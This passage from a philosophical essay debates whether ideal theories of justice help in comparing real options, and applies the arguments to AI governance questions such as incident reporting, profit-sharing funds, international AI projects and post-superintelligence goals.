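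Valentini also thinks Sen's examples are too easy. We don't need any theory, ideal or otherwise, to know that a society with arbitrary arrests is worse than an otherwise identical society without them. Theory becomes useful when people hesitate or disagree, for example about whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is worse than one that leaves some in destitution. Rawls's principles settle some comparisons of this sort, because he gives the basic liberties priority over opportunity, and opportunity priority over the distribution of wealth. But they don't settle how to trade one basic liberty against another. Valentini sees this as unfinished work rather than a reason to abandon Rawls's approach.

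This is a good defence of Rawls, but accepting it means accepting much of what Sen argues. The ranking comes from the order of priority among the principles, and someone could accept that order without asking what a society that satisfied all of them would look like. Sen allows that some theorists of the ideal have produced arguments that also apply to comparisons, but he denies that identifying the ideal is itself enough to produce a ranking.

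Another of Valentini's replies is harder to reconcile with Sen's view. Justice may have an upper limit, whereas total happiness can in principle always increase. If so, a government has to know where the limit is to decide whether to keep reforming or protect what it has. A country that shared out the profits of AI would eventually have to ask whether the shares were fair, and knowing that they were fairer than last year's would not settle the question. Most governments are far from that point, though, and need to compare policies first.

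Adam Swift, in *The Value of Philosophy in Nonideal Circumstances* (2008), explains how work on ideals and work on comparisons can overlap. In his division of labour, social scientists find out which options are feasible and what would follow from them, and philosophers say how good or bad the results would be. To do this, philosophers must know which values matter and how much, and a serious attempt to describe an ideal requires the same knowledge. A philosopher who said only that the best society had no poverty and no censorship would not help anyone choose between two flawed bills, but she might help a great deal if she also explained how much censorship she would accept to end poverty.

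The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Critics of ideal theory mostly attack the claim that it has priority, meaning that we have to settle what is ideal before we can reason systematically about anything less. Rawls made that claim, but many defenders of ideal theory now claim only that it has some value, which critics need not deny. For example, thinking about an ideal AI agency may help a diplomat notice that a draft treaty gives poor countries no vote, though she might also have noticed this by imagining a terrible agency or reading the history of a real one.

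### The road to somewhere better

A. John Simmons, in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), defends a larger role for ideals. He doesn't dispute that we can compare the heights of two mountains without referring to a third. But he argues that if we eventually want to stand on the highest peak, climbing the higher of two nearby hills may take us away from it. Likewise, he argues, we can't know whether we are moving toward justice without knowing what justice would look like.

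Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, illustrates this argument with numbers. A society starts at 50 on a scale where 100 is full justice. One reform would raise it to 70, after which it could get no further than 80. Another would raise it to only 55, but the society could later reach 95. Reformers who compare only the first steps will choose the first reform and lose the chance to reach 95.

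The example shows that it can be a mistake to look only one step ahead. The reason is that 95 is better than 80, which is a comparison between two imperfect societies, the kind Sen recommends. The conclusion would be the same without the figure of 100. The reformers also need facts that are not part of any ideal. The slower path gives up 15 points a year at first and gains 15 points a year later, so it comes out ahead in total only if the second stage lasts longer than the first. The slower path may also fail. If the society might get stuck at 55, the chance of reaching 95 must exceed 62.5 per cent to beat a certain 80, even ignoring the early losses. Gerald Gaus, another critic of ideal theory, doubts that anyone knows enough about societies very different from their own to make such estimates.

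Robeyns could answer that the reformers still have to know what counts as better in the long run, and that this is all she means by an ideal. For her, an ideal needn't be complete or uncontroversial, and it can consist of several vague principles that people have yet to weigh against one another. An ideal in this sense is hard to do without, but it needn't include a picture of the future. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "ideal", since Sen denies that we need a description of the perfect society, while Robeyns insists that we need standards.

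Her other argument doesn't depend on paths. In liberal societies, many people believe that men and women are already treated equally. To test whether anything remains to be done, someone has to say what full equality would consist of. A reader of an earlier version (Robeyns 2010, *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*) suggested the quicker test of asking whether the claim is about the real world. That is enough to cast doubt on a claim of perfection, but it doesn't show what is still unequal.

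Companies that sell AI make similar claims. Suppose one says its recruitment software treats every applicant fairly. If the software rejects everyone over fifty, critics can refute the claim without any theory of perfect fairness. But the software might be equally accurate for men and women while recommending fewer women for interview. Whether this is unfair depends on what fair treatment requires, and critics will have to defend an answer to that question.

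Robeyns thinks that hard cases require ideals, but she agrees with Sen that theorists should spend less time developing them. At some point, she argues, further detail about perfect justice makes almost no practical difference. She thinks that philosophy departments give too much status to people who supply such detail, and too little to those who work with policy scholars or activists on particular injustices.

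Robeyns's conclusion about effort doesn't transfer easily to AI governance. She is criticising a discipline in which she thinks ideal theory has too much prestige, whereas Dafoe found ideal governance to be the least developed part of his field. The right balance might lie between the two, in which case philosophers should do less ideal theory and AI governance researchers should do more. Chris Bertram disputed her diagnosis of philosophy in a reply to an earlier version, arguing that Rawls and his followers are already very practical, if abstract. He also predicted that theorists who switched to policy studies would soon return to abstract argument, because people would ask them to justify the values behind their policies.

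### Nirvana and AI regulation

The economist Harold Demsetz made a complaint similar to Sen's in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which people find a gap between an ideal and a real arrangement and conclude that the real one is inefficient. He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in research because it is risky, and that the government or some other body that doesn't depend on profit should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that studying only the companies can't show whether the government would do better.

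Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds three of Demsetz's fallacies in proposals for regulating AI. One is the "grass is always greener" fallacy, which is to assume that an alternative would be better without examining its flaws. People recommend human oversight because machines make mistakes, without checking how many mistakes the overseers would make. They recommend licences and audits because companies seek profit, without checking whether officials have the expertise to issue or conduct them.

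The "free lunch" fallacy is to overlook the drawbacks of a remedy. Zhang's example is an article in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Zhang reads as requiring that chatbots carry no risk at all. Such a rule gives companies a strong incentive to make their chatbots refuse any question that might cause trouble, which would deprive users of harmless answers as well as harmful ones.

The remaining fallacy is supposing that people could be different. Some researchers propose a legal duty for language models to tell the truth, and Zhang objects that this compares the models with a world in which nobody speaks carelessly. Zhang makes a similar objection to some rules about explaining decisions. A bank may not be able to say exactly why its software refused a loan, but it can't look inside a loan officer's brain either, and people are good at inventing respectable reasons for what they did.

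Zhang doesn't reject any particular proposal, but wants regulators to compare each one with the status quo and count the costs on both sides. This sensible advice also applies to Zhang's own claims. Zhang writes that, given enough market pressure, AI companies will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", which sounds like an ideal market. A regulator who takes Demsetz seriously should compare real companies with real officials, and may find that each does some tasks better.

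A regulator may also accept a bad practice because it is normal. If loan officers discriminate against some applicants, a regulator who compares software only with the status quo might approve a program that discriminates just as often. An ideal of equal treatment gives her a reason to look for something better than both. She still has to show that the better system is available and worth its cost, a step the nirvana approach leaves out.

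So Demsetz's objection applies to the inference from "this falls short of the ideal" to "we should replace it". People can use ideals without making that inference. Dafoe, for instance, wanted models of governance that were realistic and self-enforcing as well as appealing. A regulator who follows Zhang's advice also needs standards. If a strict rule prevents some harm but also deprives users of some useful answers, she has to decide how much each matters, and she can't do that from information about the status quo alone.

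### A choice that needs no ideal: incident reports

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require AI companies to report serious failures to a regulator, such as a system deleting a hospital's records or helping a customer commit fraud. The alternative is to have no such law and rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

The choice between these two options looks like the comparison between Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Legislators can want to know when AI goes wrong whether they hope it will one day do all the work or very little. They need to know how much the regulator would learn, what the reports would cost, and whether companies would stop looking for failures that they would then have to report. A more detailed picture of the good society would not help answer these difficult questions.

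Simmons's worry about paths has little force here either, because a reporting law closes off few options. The legislature can repeal the law if the reports turn out to be useless, and reports that reveal serious problems will be useful whichever direction policy takes next. A regulator that collects reports may later ask for the power to license companies, but a legislator can take account of that by comparing countries with and without licensing.

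The choice still depends on values. Someone has to think that preventing the harm is worth the paperwork, and a legislator who strongly objects to compulsory disclosure might not. Almost everyone agrees that deleting hospital records is bad, so the disagreement stays small. It would grow if the law also covered subtler harms. For example, if a chatbot made many of its users reluctant to talk to other people, some legislators would call that an incident the company should report, while others would take it as a sign that people like the product. To settle this, they would have to discuss what a good relationship between people and AI systems looks like, and Robeyns's argument about subtle injustices would then apply.

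### A choice about what work is for

Now suppose AI has put many people out of work, and a country with 100 million adults raises $200 billion a year from a tax on AI companies. It could put the money into a profit-sharing fund that pays every adult $2,000 a year, or it could subsidise human jobs, paying $20,000 a year for each of 10 million jobs that machines would otherwise do equally well. For simplicity, assume the whole subsidy goes to the workers, who would otherwise have no job.

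People receive $200 billion in total under either policy, so the choice between them depends on two other questions. One is the familiar question of whether it is fairer to give a modest amount to everybody or a large amount to a tenth of the adults. The other is whether the work itself is good for the people who do it. If work is only a way of earning money, the subsidy makes 10 million people spend their days on tasks that a machine could do for them. If work also gives them purpose, skills and company, the fund leaves them without these benefits, and $2,000 won't buy them.

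Robeyns compares two countries in a similar example in her earlier version. One has many badly paid workers with little protection, while the other protects its workers well but has more long-term unemployment. Which country is more just depends partly on whether being poor is worse than being trapped without a job. She concludes that people need ideals of justice to answer that question, such as an account of equal opportunity or of the quality of life.

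Her example does show that they need more than the facts, but an account of the quality of life is not a picture of a perfect society. A legislator could decide how much income meaningful work is worth to the person who has it, and choose between the fund and the subsidy on that basis, without any view about how people would live in the best possible future. Participants in the World Economic Forum's workshops disagreed about a basic income, and they could have disagreed in the same way about next year's budget.

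The legislator would also need to know roughly how much income would compensate someone for losing a job they valued, because ranking her values wouldn't be enough. If she ranked income strictly above work, one extra dollar for the poor would outweigh any number of lost jobs, which hardly anyone believes. If she ranked work strictly above income, she would have to let people go hungry to save a single job.

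Thinking about an ideal may help her find one. People who lose their jobs usually lose their income too, so it is hard to tell which loss is hurting them. She can separate the two by imagining a society in which everyone has plenty of money and nobody has to work, and asking whether anything would be missing. If she thinks something would be, she must value work for more than its wages. People who have retired early or inherited a fortune may be a better guide than her imagination, although they live among people who still work, which may affect how they feel about their leisure.

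An ideal would be more essential if there were a right amount of work, and both more and less were worse. Suppose that she thinks people live best with fifteen hours of paid work a week. She can't rank a ten-hour week against a thirty-hour week simply by preferring more work or less. Ten is closer to fifteen, but even here the values behind the ideal are a better guide than the distance from it. She presumably favours fifteen hours because of what work gives people and what it takes from them, and those reasons apply directly to ten and thirty hours. They might favour thirty, for instance if people who worked only ten hours never got to know their colleagues.

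Legislators who don't share these values may not agree on the two policies, and Sen expects this. In his best-known example, three children claim the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is the poorest, and Carla made it. He thinks each has a serious and impartial argument, and that there may be no perfectly just answer everyone would accept. He proposes acting on the comparisons people do share.

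One legislator might prefer the fund to the subsidy and the subsidy to doing nothing, while another prefers the subsidy to the fund and the fund to doing nothing. They disagree about which policy is best, but both would reject doing nothing. If a third prefers the fund to doing nothing but ranks the subsidy last because he thinks subsidies waste money, all three agree only that the fund is better than nothing. Bénicourt's objection to Sen is that such agreement extends only as far as people's views overlap, and each new legislator can only shrink it. The three could still set up the fund together, but the legislator who wanted the subsidy would still think they had missed a better option. To change her mind, the others would have to argue with her about what work is for.

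## Whether aiming at a distant ideal leads policy astray

People also use ideals as long-term goals. A minister who thinks all countries should eventually develop AI together may support a policy today because it looks like a step toward this, even though another policy would do more good next year. Several philosophers think she is likely to make a mistake. They argue that a country can become worse as it moves closer to an ideal, and that nobody can see a distant ideal clearly enough to justify giving up a nearby improvement for it.

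### Closer to the ideal but worse off

Lipsey and Lancaster's economic theory of the second best shows how moving closer to an ideal can do harm. When a market can't meet one condition for efficiency, breaking another as well may lead to a better outcome.

Suppose a single company makes a chemical. Each tonne costs $4 to produce and does $8 of damage to people downstream, so the full cost is $12. The company can sell *Q* tonnes at a price of 20 − *Q* dollars. In an efficient market, producers would pay for the damage and competition would hold prices down to costs. But nobody can trace the pollution, so the government can't make the company pay. Should it at least bring in competitors?

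The company's profit is (20 − *Q* − 4) × *Q*, which is highest when it sells eight tonnes at $12. That price happens to equal the full cost, so the monopoly produces the efficient amount. Competitors would push the price down to $4 and sales up to sixteen tonnes. Buyers value the extra eight tonnes at between $4 and $12 each, but each costs society $12, so the extra sales create a loss of $32, which cancels the entire net benefit of the first eight.

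If the damage were only $1 a tonne, competition would be an improvement, even though the producers still wouldn't pay for the damage. So the theory shows that a government can't tell from the ideal alone whether a partial step towards it will help, not that such steps usually do harm. In this case, the government has to find out how much damage the chemical does.

A treaty on AI could run into the same problem. Perhaps the ideal is for every country to limit its largest training runs and publish its research. But if one country refuses the limit, the others might do better to keep their research private, because publishing it may help that country get ahead.

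A defender of the ideal could reply that publishing has not moved these countries closer to it, because the point of the ideal was safety and they are now less safe. The philosopher Jacob Barrett argues that this kind of reply makes the ideal redundant, because the countries can ask directly what would make them safer. The ideal was redundant in the same way in the comparison between the two AI bills.

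### Wiens's argument against ideal targets

Wiens (2014) goes further in *Against Ideal Guidance*, arguing that ideals are no use for choosing what to aim at. He divides a political theory into values, assumptions and principles. Values, such as freedom and security, rank possible worlds. Assumptions limit which worlds the theorist considers, and principles describe what the best of those worlds have in common. Rawls, for example, assumes that citizens want to comply with just rules and that their society has no dealings with other societies. His principles describe the best societies under those assumptions. The same values might support different principles if the assumptions changed.

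The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. We should aim for the best feasible worlds, meaning the best that people can reach from here, and so for the principles that hold in them.
2. An ideal theory supplies the principles that hold in the best worlds under the theorist's assumptions.
3. If those assumptions match reality, the two sets of principles are the same. But to know that they match, we must investigate what is feasible and find the best feasible worlds.
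4. If the assumptions don't match reality, the ideal could still guide us, provided that the best feasible principles are the ones most similar to it. The second best shows that we can't take this for granted. To check it, we must again find the best feasible worlds.
5. Once we have found the best feasible worlds, we can read off their principles without looking at the ideal.

So, Wiens concludes, the ideal adds nothing to what we would already have to know in order to use it.

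He also argues that principles suited to ideal conditions can rank real options badly. His example is Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off as much as possible. Suppose rich investors can easily move their money abroad and threaten to do so unless the government cuts their taxes. In dollar amounts that keep Wiens's proportions, giving in leaves the poorest with $10,000 each and the richest with $1.3 million, while refusing leaves them with $9,000 and $450,000. The principle favours giving in, but Wiens thinks that the values behind it, such as equal respect among citizens, favour refusing. Investors couldn't make this threat in Rawls's closed society.

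A family living on $9,000 might well prefer the extra $1,000 to a stand against the rich, so the example isn't decisive. But it shows that a principle can fit some circumstances better than others. The owners of a large AI company could make the same threat, and a theory that assumed they were public-spirited would be a poor guide to responding.

### Erman and Möller's objection

Eva Erman and Niklas Möller, professors at Stockholm University, object that the last step of the argument proves very little. People who already know the principles of the best feasible worlds don't need an ideal, but nobody starts with that knowledge. People can just as well begin with ideal principles and then ask whether a real society could live by them. Erman and Möller think people usually have to work in this order, because "the best feasible world" means nothing until a theory explains what makes a world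 good. They add that the reasoning behind an ideal can be useful even where its principles are not. Rawls, for example, had to work out how to balance freedom against equality, and that work can help someone compare two unjust societies.

Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, calls these criticisms "largely correct" and rebuilds the argument. He now distinguishes more sharply between the principles of an ideal theory and the standard a theorist uses to choose them. The standard specifies which values matter and how much each one counts. He argues that we need this kind of standard to find the best feasible world, but not an ideal theory. The ideal theorist needs the standard too, because without it Rawls's only reason for recommending his principles would be that they best satisfy those same principles.

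The new version also makes two assumptions explicit. The first, which is hard to deny, is that some feasible arrangements break the ideal theorist's assumptions. The second is that one of these arrangements might be better than any feasible arrangement that satisfies them. This is possible because the favourable conditions that the theorist assumes need not be the best that people could achieve. For example, a theorist might assume honest AI companies and therefore leave out inspectors. A country with a few dishonest companies and good inspectors could be safer, because the inspectors would also catch honest mistakes.

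Wiens now concludes only that the content of an ideal theory is redundant for specifying a long-term objective and for ranking feasible options. It may be useful for other purposes, such as exploring what a concept like equality implies, much as scientists explore a simplified model. He also allows that people might achieve more by aiming at an ideal they will never reach. He asks only that anyone who believes this compare the likely results with those of aiming at something else.

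This reply deals with the complaint about empty labels, but it still sets a very high standard of proof. We would have to identify the best feasible arrangement before accepting an ideal as our objective, and Wiens doubts that anyone can. He treats this as an objection to ideals, but it applies equally to any other claim to have found the best long-term objective, and in practice people settle for objectives that are probably good. An ideal could be evidence that an objective is probably good, just as a drug's success in a test tube is a reason to try it in patients, though it may well fail. Wiens could answer that researchers have seen many drugs go from test tube to patient and know roughly how often they succeed, whereas nobody has a comparable record for ideal societies.

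The argument also doesn't apply to much of AI ideal governance. It concerns theories that set feasibility aside, whereas Dafoe asked for realistic, self-enforcing models. A researcher who designs an international AI agency by studying which countries would join and what would stop them from leaving is already doing the kind of inquiry Wiens recommends. Wiens wants social scientists to help choose the aims of policy as well as carry them out.

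### Gaus's choice

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus grants Simmons's point that someone who wants to reach the highest peak may need to know where it is. He then asks what the landscape would have to be like for this to be true, and whether anyone could map it.

Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, sets out Gaus's model, which places all possible societies on a landscape. Societies with similar institutions are neighbours, and more just ones are higher up. If the landscape is smooth and has one peak, like Mount Fuji, reformers only have to keep climbing. If it is extremely jagged, the smallest reform may lead to a great gain or a disaster, and a map would have to be impossibly precise. An ideal is useful only if the landscape is moderately rugged, so that reformers can judge the next step fairly well but may climb a peak that isn't the highest.

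On such terrain, reformers must sometimes choose between climbing the nearest hill and crossing lower ground towards a higher peak. Gaus calls this "The Choice". They can be fairly sure of the nearby improvement, which may be large, but much less sure of the distant peak. If they head for it and have misjudged its height or position, they will have given up a real gain for nothing.

Estimates of how just a society would be get worse the further it is from our own, because they require predicting how its institutions would work together. In *Public Policy after Utopia*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Wilkinson (2017) points out that all the evidence for such predictions comes from societies that exist or have existed. The less a proposed society resembles them, the more its supporters have to guess. He writes that he has followed the research on minimum wages for almost twenty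 years and still can't say in advance how employers will adjust to an increase. Replacing a whole economic system involves far more unknowns.

The errors could build up quickly. Suppose a reformer has a 90 per cent chance of being right about the effect of any single change. If she makes ten changes and her errors are independent, she has only a 35 per cent chance of being right about all of them. The ten changes also form 45 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way she did not expect. Distant effects are also harder to predict. Gaus cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, in which even the most talented forecasters did little better than chance on social questions much more than ten years ahead.

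Wilkinson also thinks that ideals distort people's view of the present. He cites an edition of the freedom index from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which Denmark comes fifth, Finland ninth and the Netherlands tenth, although their governments are among the world's biggest spenders. He is confident that most American libertarians would rank such countries too low, because they imagine a free society as one with hardly any taxes, but he hasn't tested this. If he is right, it would be evidence that ideals bias people, which is a different problem from distance. He overstates the problem of distance when he writes that predictions about radical change are unlikely to be better than random. No society has yet put every citizen under constant AI surveillance, but we can be fairly confident that dissidents would suffer in one that did.

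The contrast between near and distant goals is also weaker for AI than for taxes or wages. Even a licensing law that one country could pass next year goes beyond the available evidence if it covers systems more capable than any that exist. An international project to build such systems is even harder to assess, because its designers have to predict how rival governments will behave as well as what the technology will do.

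One way to improve an uncertain picture of a distant society is to consult people who think differently. Suppose three experts score the society at 60, 80 and 100, and the truth is 90. They are off by 30, 10 and 10, while their average, 80, is off by 10. Gaus relies on the diversity prediction theorem, by which the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates (here, about 367 − 267 = 100). This works only if the experts are estimating the same thing. People who think differently also tend to disagree about what makes a society good, and averaging a score for security with a score for personal freedom doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth about either. Gaus concludes that free and diverse societies will never agree on a single ideal to pursue.

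He also thinks that an ideal theorist must always insist on pursuing the ideal, since otherwise there would be no point in having one. Wiens finds this hasty. Someone could use an ideal to see what they would lose in the long run by climbing the nearby hill, and then decide to climb it anyway.

### Reforms that interact

Critics of ideal theory often recommend solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, argues that this isn't good enough either, because solutions interact. Two reforms that would each help alone can do harm together. A country might let AI companies choose their own auditors, which would keep audits cheap. Or it might protect audited companies from some lawsuits, which would encourage them to accept audits. If it did both, a company could choose a lenient auditor and still be protected from those lawsuits.

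The order of reforms can matter too. Barrett gives the example of people who want generous welfare and open borders, but worry that opening the borders first would destroy support for the welfare state. In AI policy, a government that subsidises a national champion now may make the company rich enough to block an international agreement later.

These examples seem to show that reformers need to know the best combination of policies to avoid steps that lead away from it, but Barrett thinks the same interactions make that combination impossible to identify. The ideal also changes as circumstances do. The ideal regulator for a world in which AI needs enormous data centres may be useless once a small company can train a dangerous system on a few computers. Some defenders of ideal theory therefore treat their ideals as provisional and revise them along the way. Barrett replies that admitting an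 ideal will change is no reason to pursue it, especially if pursuing it leaves us in a situation we can't easily get out of. He prefers long-term thinking that doesn't specify an end state.

*Social Reform in a Complex World* calls the difficulties for ideal theory "insurmountable", which seems too strong. A reformer needs some thought but no special insight to foresee trouble between the two audit rules, and if she can foresee it, she already knows something about the longer run. How far ahead she can see is a matter of degree. In later work, Barrett himself allows that progress towards an ideal could have mild weight when other considerations are nearly tied. Whether it deserves more weight depends on how confident reformers are and how confident they need to be.

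### How sure would we have to be?

Suppose, using invented scores, that a country's present situation scores 40. One step to the left would bring it to 55, where it would stay. The path to the right goes down to 30, then up to 45 and on to an ideal of 90. If the country fails to complete this path, it ends up at 30.

Let *p* be the chance of completing the path. Going right has an expected score of 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 60*p*. This exceeds 55 only if *p* is greater than 25/60, or about 42 per cent. Now suppose the planners have overestimated the ideal and it is actually worth 60. Going right then has an expected score of 30 + 30*p*, so *p* must exceed 25/30, or about 83 per cent.

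For AI, the left step could be binding national rules in a country whose companies have so far made only voluntary promises. The right-hand path leads to joint international development, in which the leading countries build advanced AI together instead of racing. To start on that path, the country opens its laboratories to foreign partners and postpones its own rules so that they can negotiate common ones. Its score falls to 30 because for a while it has neither national rules nor a working partnership. A small project with a few allies raises the score to 45, and a full project that includes its rivals would raise it to 90. If the talks collapse, the country will have shared its secrets and lost several years.

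After the first step, the country still needs two agreements, one with its allies and one with its rivals. If both are equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 65 per cent chance, since 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42. If the finished project were worth only 60, each would need about 91 per cent. It might well be worth that little, because a single project with no competitors could become slow and complacent, or a government could take control of it, which is one of the dangers Dafoe wanted institutions to withstand.

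The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. If the country could get back to where it started, at 40, going right would be a much better bet:

| Real value of the ideal | Chance needed if failure leaves the country at 30 | Chance needed if failure leaves it at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 42% | 30% |
| 75 | 56% | 43% |
| 60 | 83% | 75% |

These thresholds would be higher if they counted the years the country spends at 30 and 45 on the way. They also assume that national rules score 55. If those rules scored only 45, a 25 per cent chance of reaching 90 would be enough to justify going right. A minister therefore has to estimate how uncertain the ideal is and how good the alternative is, because uncertainty alone doesn't settle the matter.

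The calculation does support Gaus's worry. If the minister puts the chance of completing the path at 50 per cent, she should go right when the ideal is worth more than 80 and left when it is worth less. Few people could honestly claim to know whether an untried international AI project would score 75 or 85.

### When it helps to see the far side

Defenders of ideal theory reply, much as Simmons and Robeyns do, that a minister who looked only at the next step would go left without knowing that she might have given up 90. Erman and Möller add that knowing the destination matters more as one gets nearer. A traveller to the Himalayas can start by heading for northern India, but in New Delhi she has to know whether she is going to Everest or K2. They also warn that an irreversible decision, for example about nuclear power, could improve things in the short term but block the way to something better.

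The reply succeeds only if adopting national rules now would prevent the country from joining an international project later. If the country could still join on the same terms, it should take the 55 while it waits. National rules might also make joining harder without ruling it out. Suppose the chance of success is 60 per cent today and would be 50 per cent after the country had adopted its own rules. The expected score of trying would fall from 66 to 60. That 6-point loss is much smaller than the 35-point gap between 55 and 90, and a few years of better rules might make up for it.

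National rules might not make an international project harder. They would create a regulator with its own powers to protect, and companies that had spent money meeting its particular standards. But they would also train inspectors, whom an international project would need, and show other governments that the country could control its own companies. National rules could therefore be a step toward the international project. On this question, evidence about how national regulators have behaved in earlier negotiations would help the minister more than a fuller description of the finished project.

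The defenders' case is much stronger for a law that would be hard to undo. For example, a bill might give one company the exclusive right to develop the most powerful AI systems for thirty years. This could make the country safer at once, because inspectors would have only one company to watch, but it would also create a rich and powerful opponent of any international project. If the minister thinks there is a fair chance that the country will want to join such a project within thirty years, she has a reason to ask for a five-year licence instead, even if she doesn't know whether the project would score 75 or 85. Someone who had never considered joint development might not have objected to thirty years.

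## Directions and intermediate goals instead of blueprints

The minister who asked for a five-year licence wanted to keep an option open, and some writers on AI have tried to base a general positive aim on reasons like hers. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) recommend, whatever a person's politics, directions in which policy should change. William MacAskill recommends aiming for an intermediate state from which society could choose its own final goal.

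### Arrows instead of an end state

The 2018 paper assumes without argument that this century will bring superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at intellectual work. It examines how superintelligence should change people's existing priorities, without defending an ideology. It calls the result a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here, each point is a political outlook, and the arrow shows which way the people who hold it should move.

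If someone gives an objective emphasis *X* today, she should give it emphasis *f*(*X*) once AI has changed the circumstances. In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount for everybody. Suppose a conservative gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10, a socialist gives it 6, and cheap machine labour is a reason for both to add 2. Their weights become 4 and 8, so they disagree as much as before. But if a basic income makes sense to anyone whose weight is at least 3, the conservative now has a reason to vote for it, and the socialist already had one. If every ideology needed its own adjustment, *f* would be just a lookup table, and the three researchers accept that their method would then be fruitless.

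They sort their desiderata, the qualities that policy should have more of, under four headings. The efficiency desiderata protect the total benefit. Safe superintelligence should arrive, and soon enough for people alive today to enjoy it. Developers should have safety techniques that take little money or time and barely reduce performance, and change should not overwhelm existing institutions. If a failure to cooperate would otherwise destroy the world, someone should be able to prevent that in time. Prevention might require intensive global surveillance or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

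On allocation, the paper argues that everyone should share in the gains because everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could still die in an AI accident. It also favours continuity, which means avoiding unnecessary concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power.

The population desiderata concern digital minds, which might be able to suffer and would be easy to copy. If they could vote, someone could win an election by making a million copies of a supporter. A democracy would therefore have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let people buy influence by paying for copies.

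On process, the paper calls for wise and technically competent decision-makers who can either act quickly or slow AI down enough to keep up. They should also be able to revise familiar norms. For example, consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean much less if an AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A person might then need her own AI adviser before her consent counted.

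### One desideratum, two kinds of advice

Under another allocation desideratum, "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity), people should satisfy a wide range of widely acceptable values once doing so takes only a tiny share of total resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output. At the 2018 population, this would require an economy 50 to 75 times the size of 2017's. Five per cent of actual output in 2017 would have paid each person about $530. An official could therefore consistently reject a global basic income today and support one once the world is much richer, without becoming more generous.

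The advice also depends on who receives it. If a poor state with an output of $50 billion gave away 0.1 per cent of it, every person on Earth would get less than one cent. If AI had raised another state's output to $100 quadrillion, the same share would give each person about $12,500. The rich state should make sure it always gives something, and whether it gives 0.1 or 1 per cent matters less. The poor state has little reason to raise its aid budget, and would do better to press potential AI powers for a binding promise to share while nobody knows which of them will become that rich.

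Actors can also disagree about the desideratum of speed, because it combines reaching superintelligence eventually with reaching it soon. The paper suggests that medicine might free people from ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that building it now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 5 per cent. A woman of eighty who has an even chance of living another ten years has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting if developers build it now, but only 47.5 per cent if they wait. A foundation that cares mainly about future generations would rather wait, since that raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent.

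So the approach gives advice without a blueprint, but each desideratum gives only a direction for change, not an amount. A minister who learns that she should care more about both speed and safety still has to decide between them. The desiderata can also conflict, since a singleton would be an extreme concentration of power. The paper leaves concrete proposals to later research and says they would have to suit the resources and political constraints of particular actors. One reader, in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, couldn't tell what share of the key desiderata the paper had found, or why it was worth listing them so early.

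The way the researchers choose their desiderata has another limit. If AI gave two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, the general advice would be "attack each other more", but neither country would want both to follow it. The researchers therefore exclude such advice. That is sensible for a list of shared aims, but a government whose rival is already racing still has to decide whether to race too.

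### MacAskill's waystation

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has said what should come after it. He proposes an intermediate goal called viatopia, a society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody in it knows what that future is. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to look around. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

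A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a good result can't make up for a dictator's seizure of power can count the seizure against the outcome.

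If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society certain to reach 45 does not qualify as a viatopia, but one with a 60 per cent chance of 90 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, worth zero, does, because its expected value is 54. This is awkward because MacAskill also says a viatopia would probably have very low catastrophic risk. For people who reject numerical measures of value, he offers an alternative test that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 40 per cent chance of extinction fails that test, which is probably the better result for a policymaker.

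Nobody could use either definition to assess a real society, since that would require knowing how good the best feasible future is. MacAskill relies instead on features that would help a society whatever future it was heading toward. He borrows from Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" include material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition.

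He also lists conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people get what they value, and its institutions should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional. It also isn't entirely neutral, because a community that thinks technology corrupts people would not want more technology, whatever its other aims.

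### Between utopia and piecemeal repair

MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to two other attitudes, one of which is utopianism, or working out an ideal final society and aiming for it. He thinks utopians have a bad record, even leaving aside the atrocities committed for utopian ideals, because past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian. He expects our descendants to think the same of ours.

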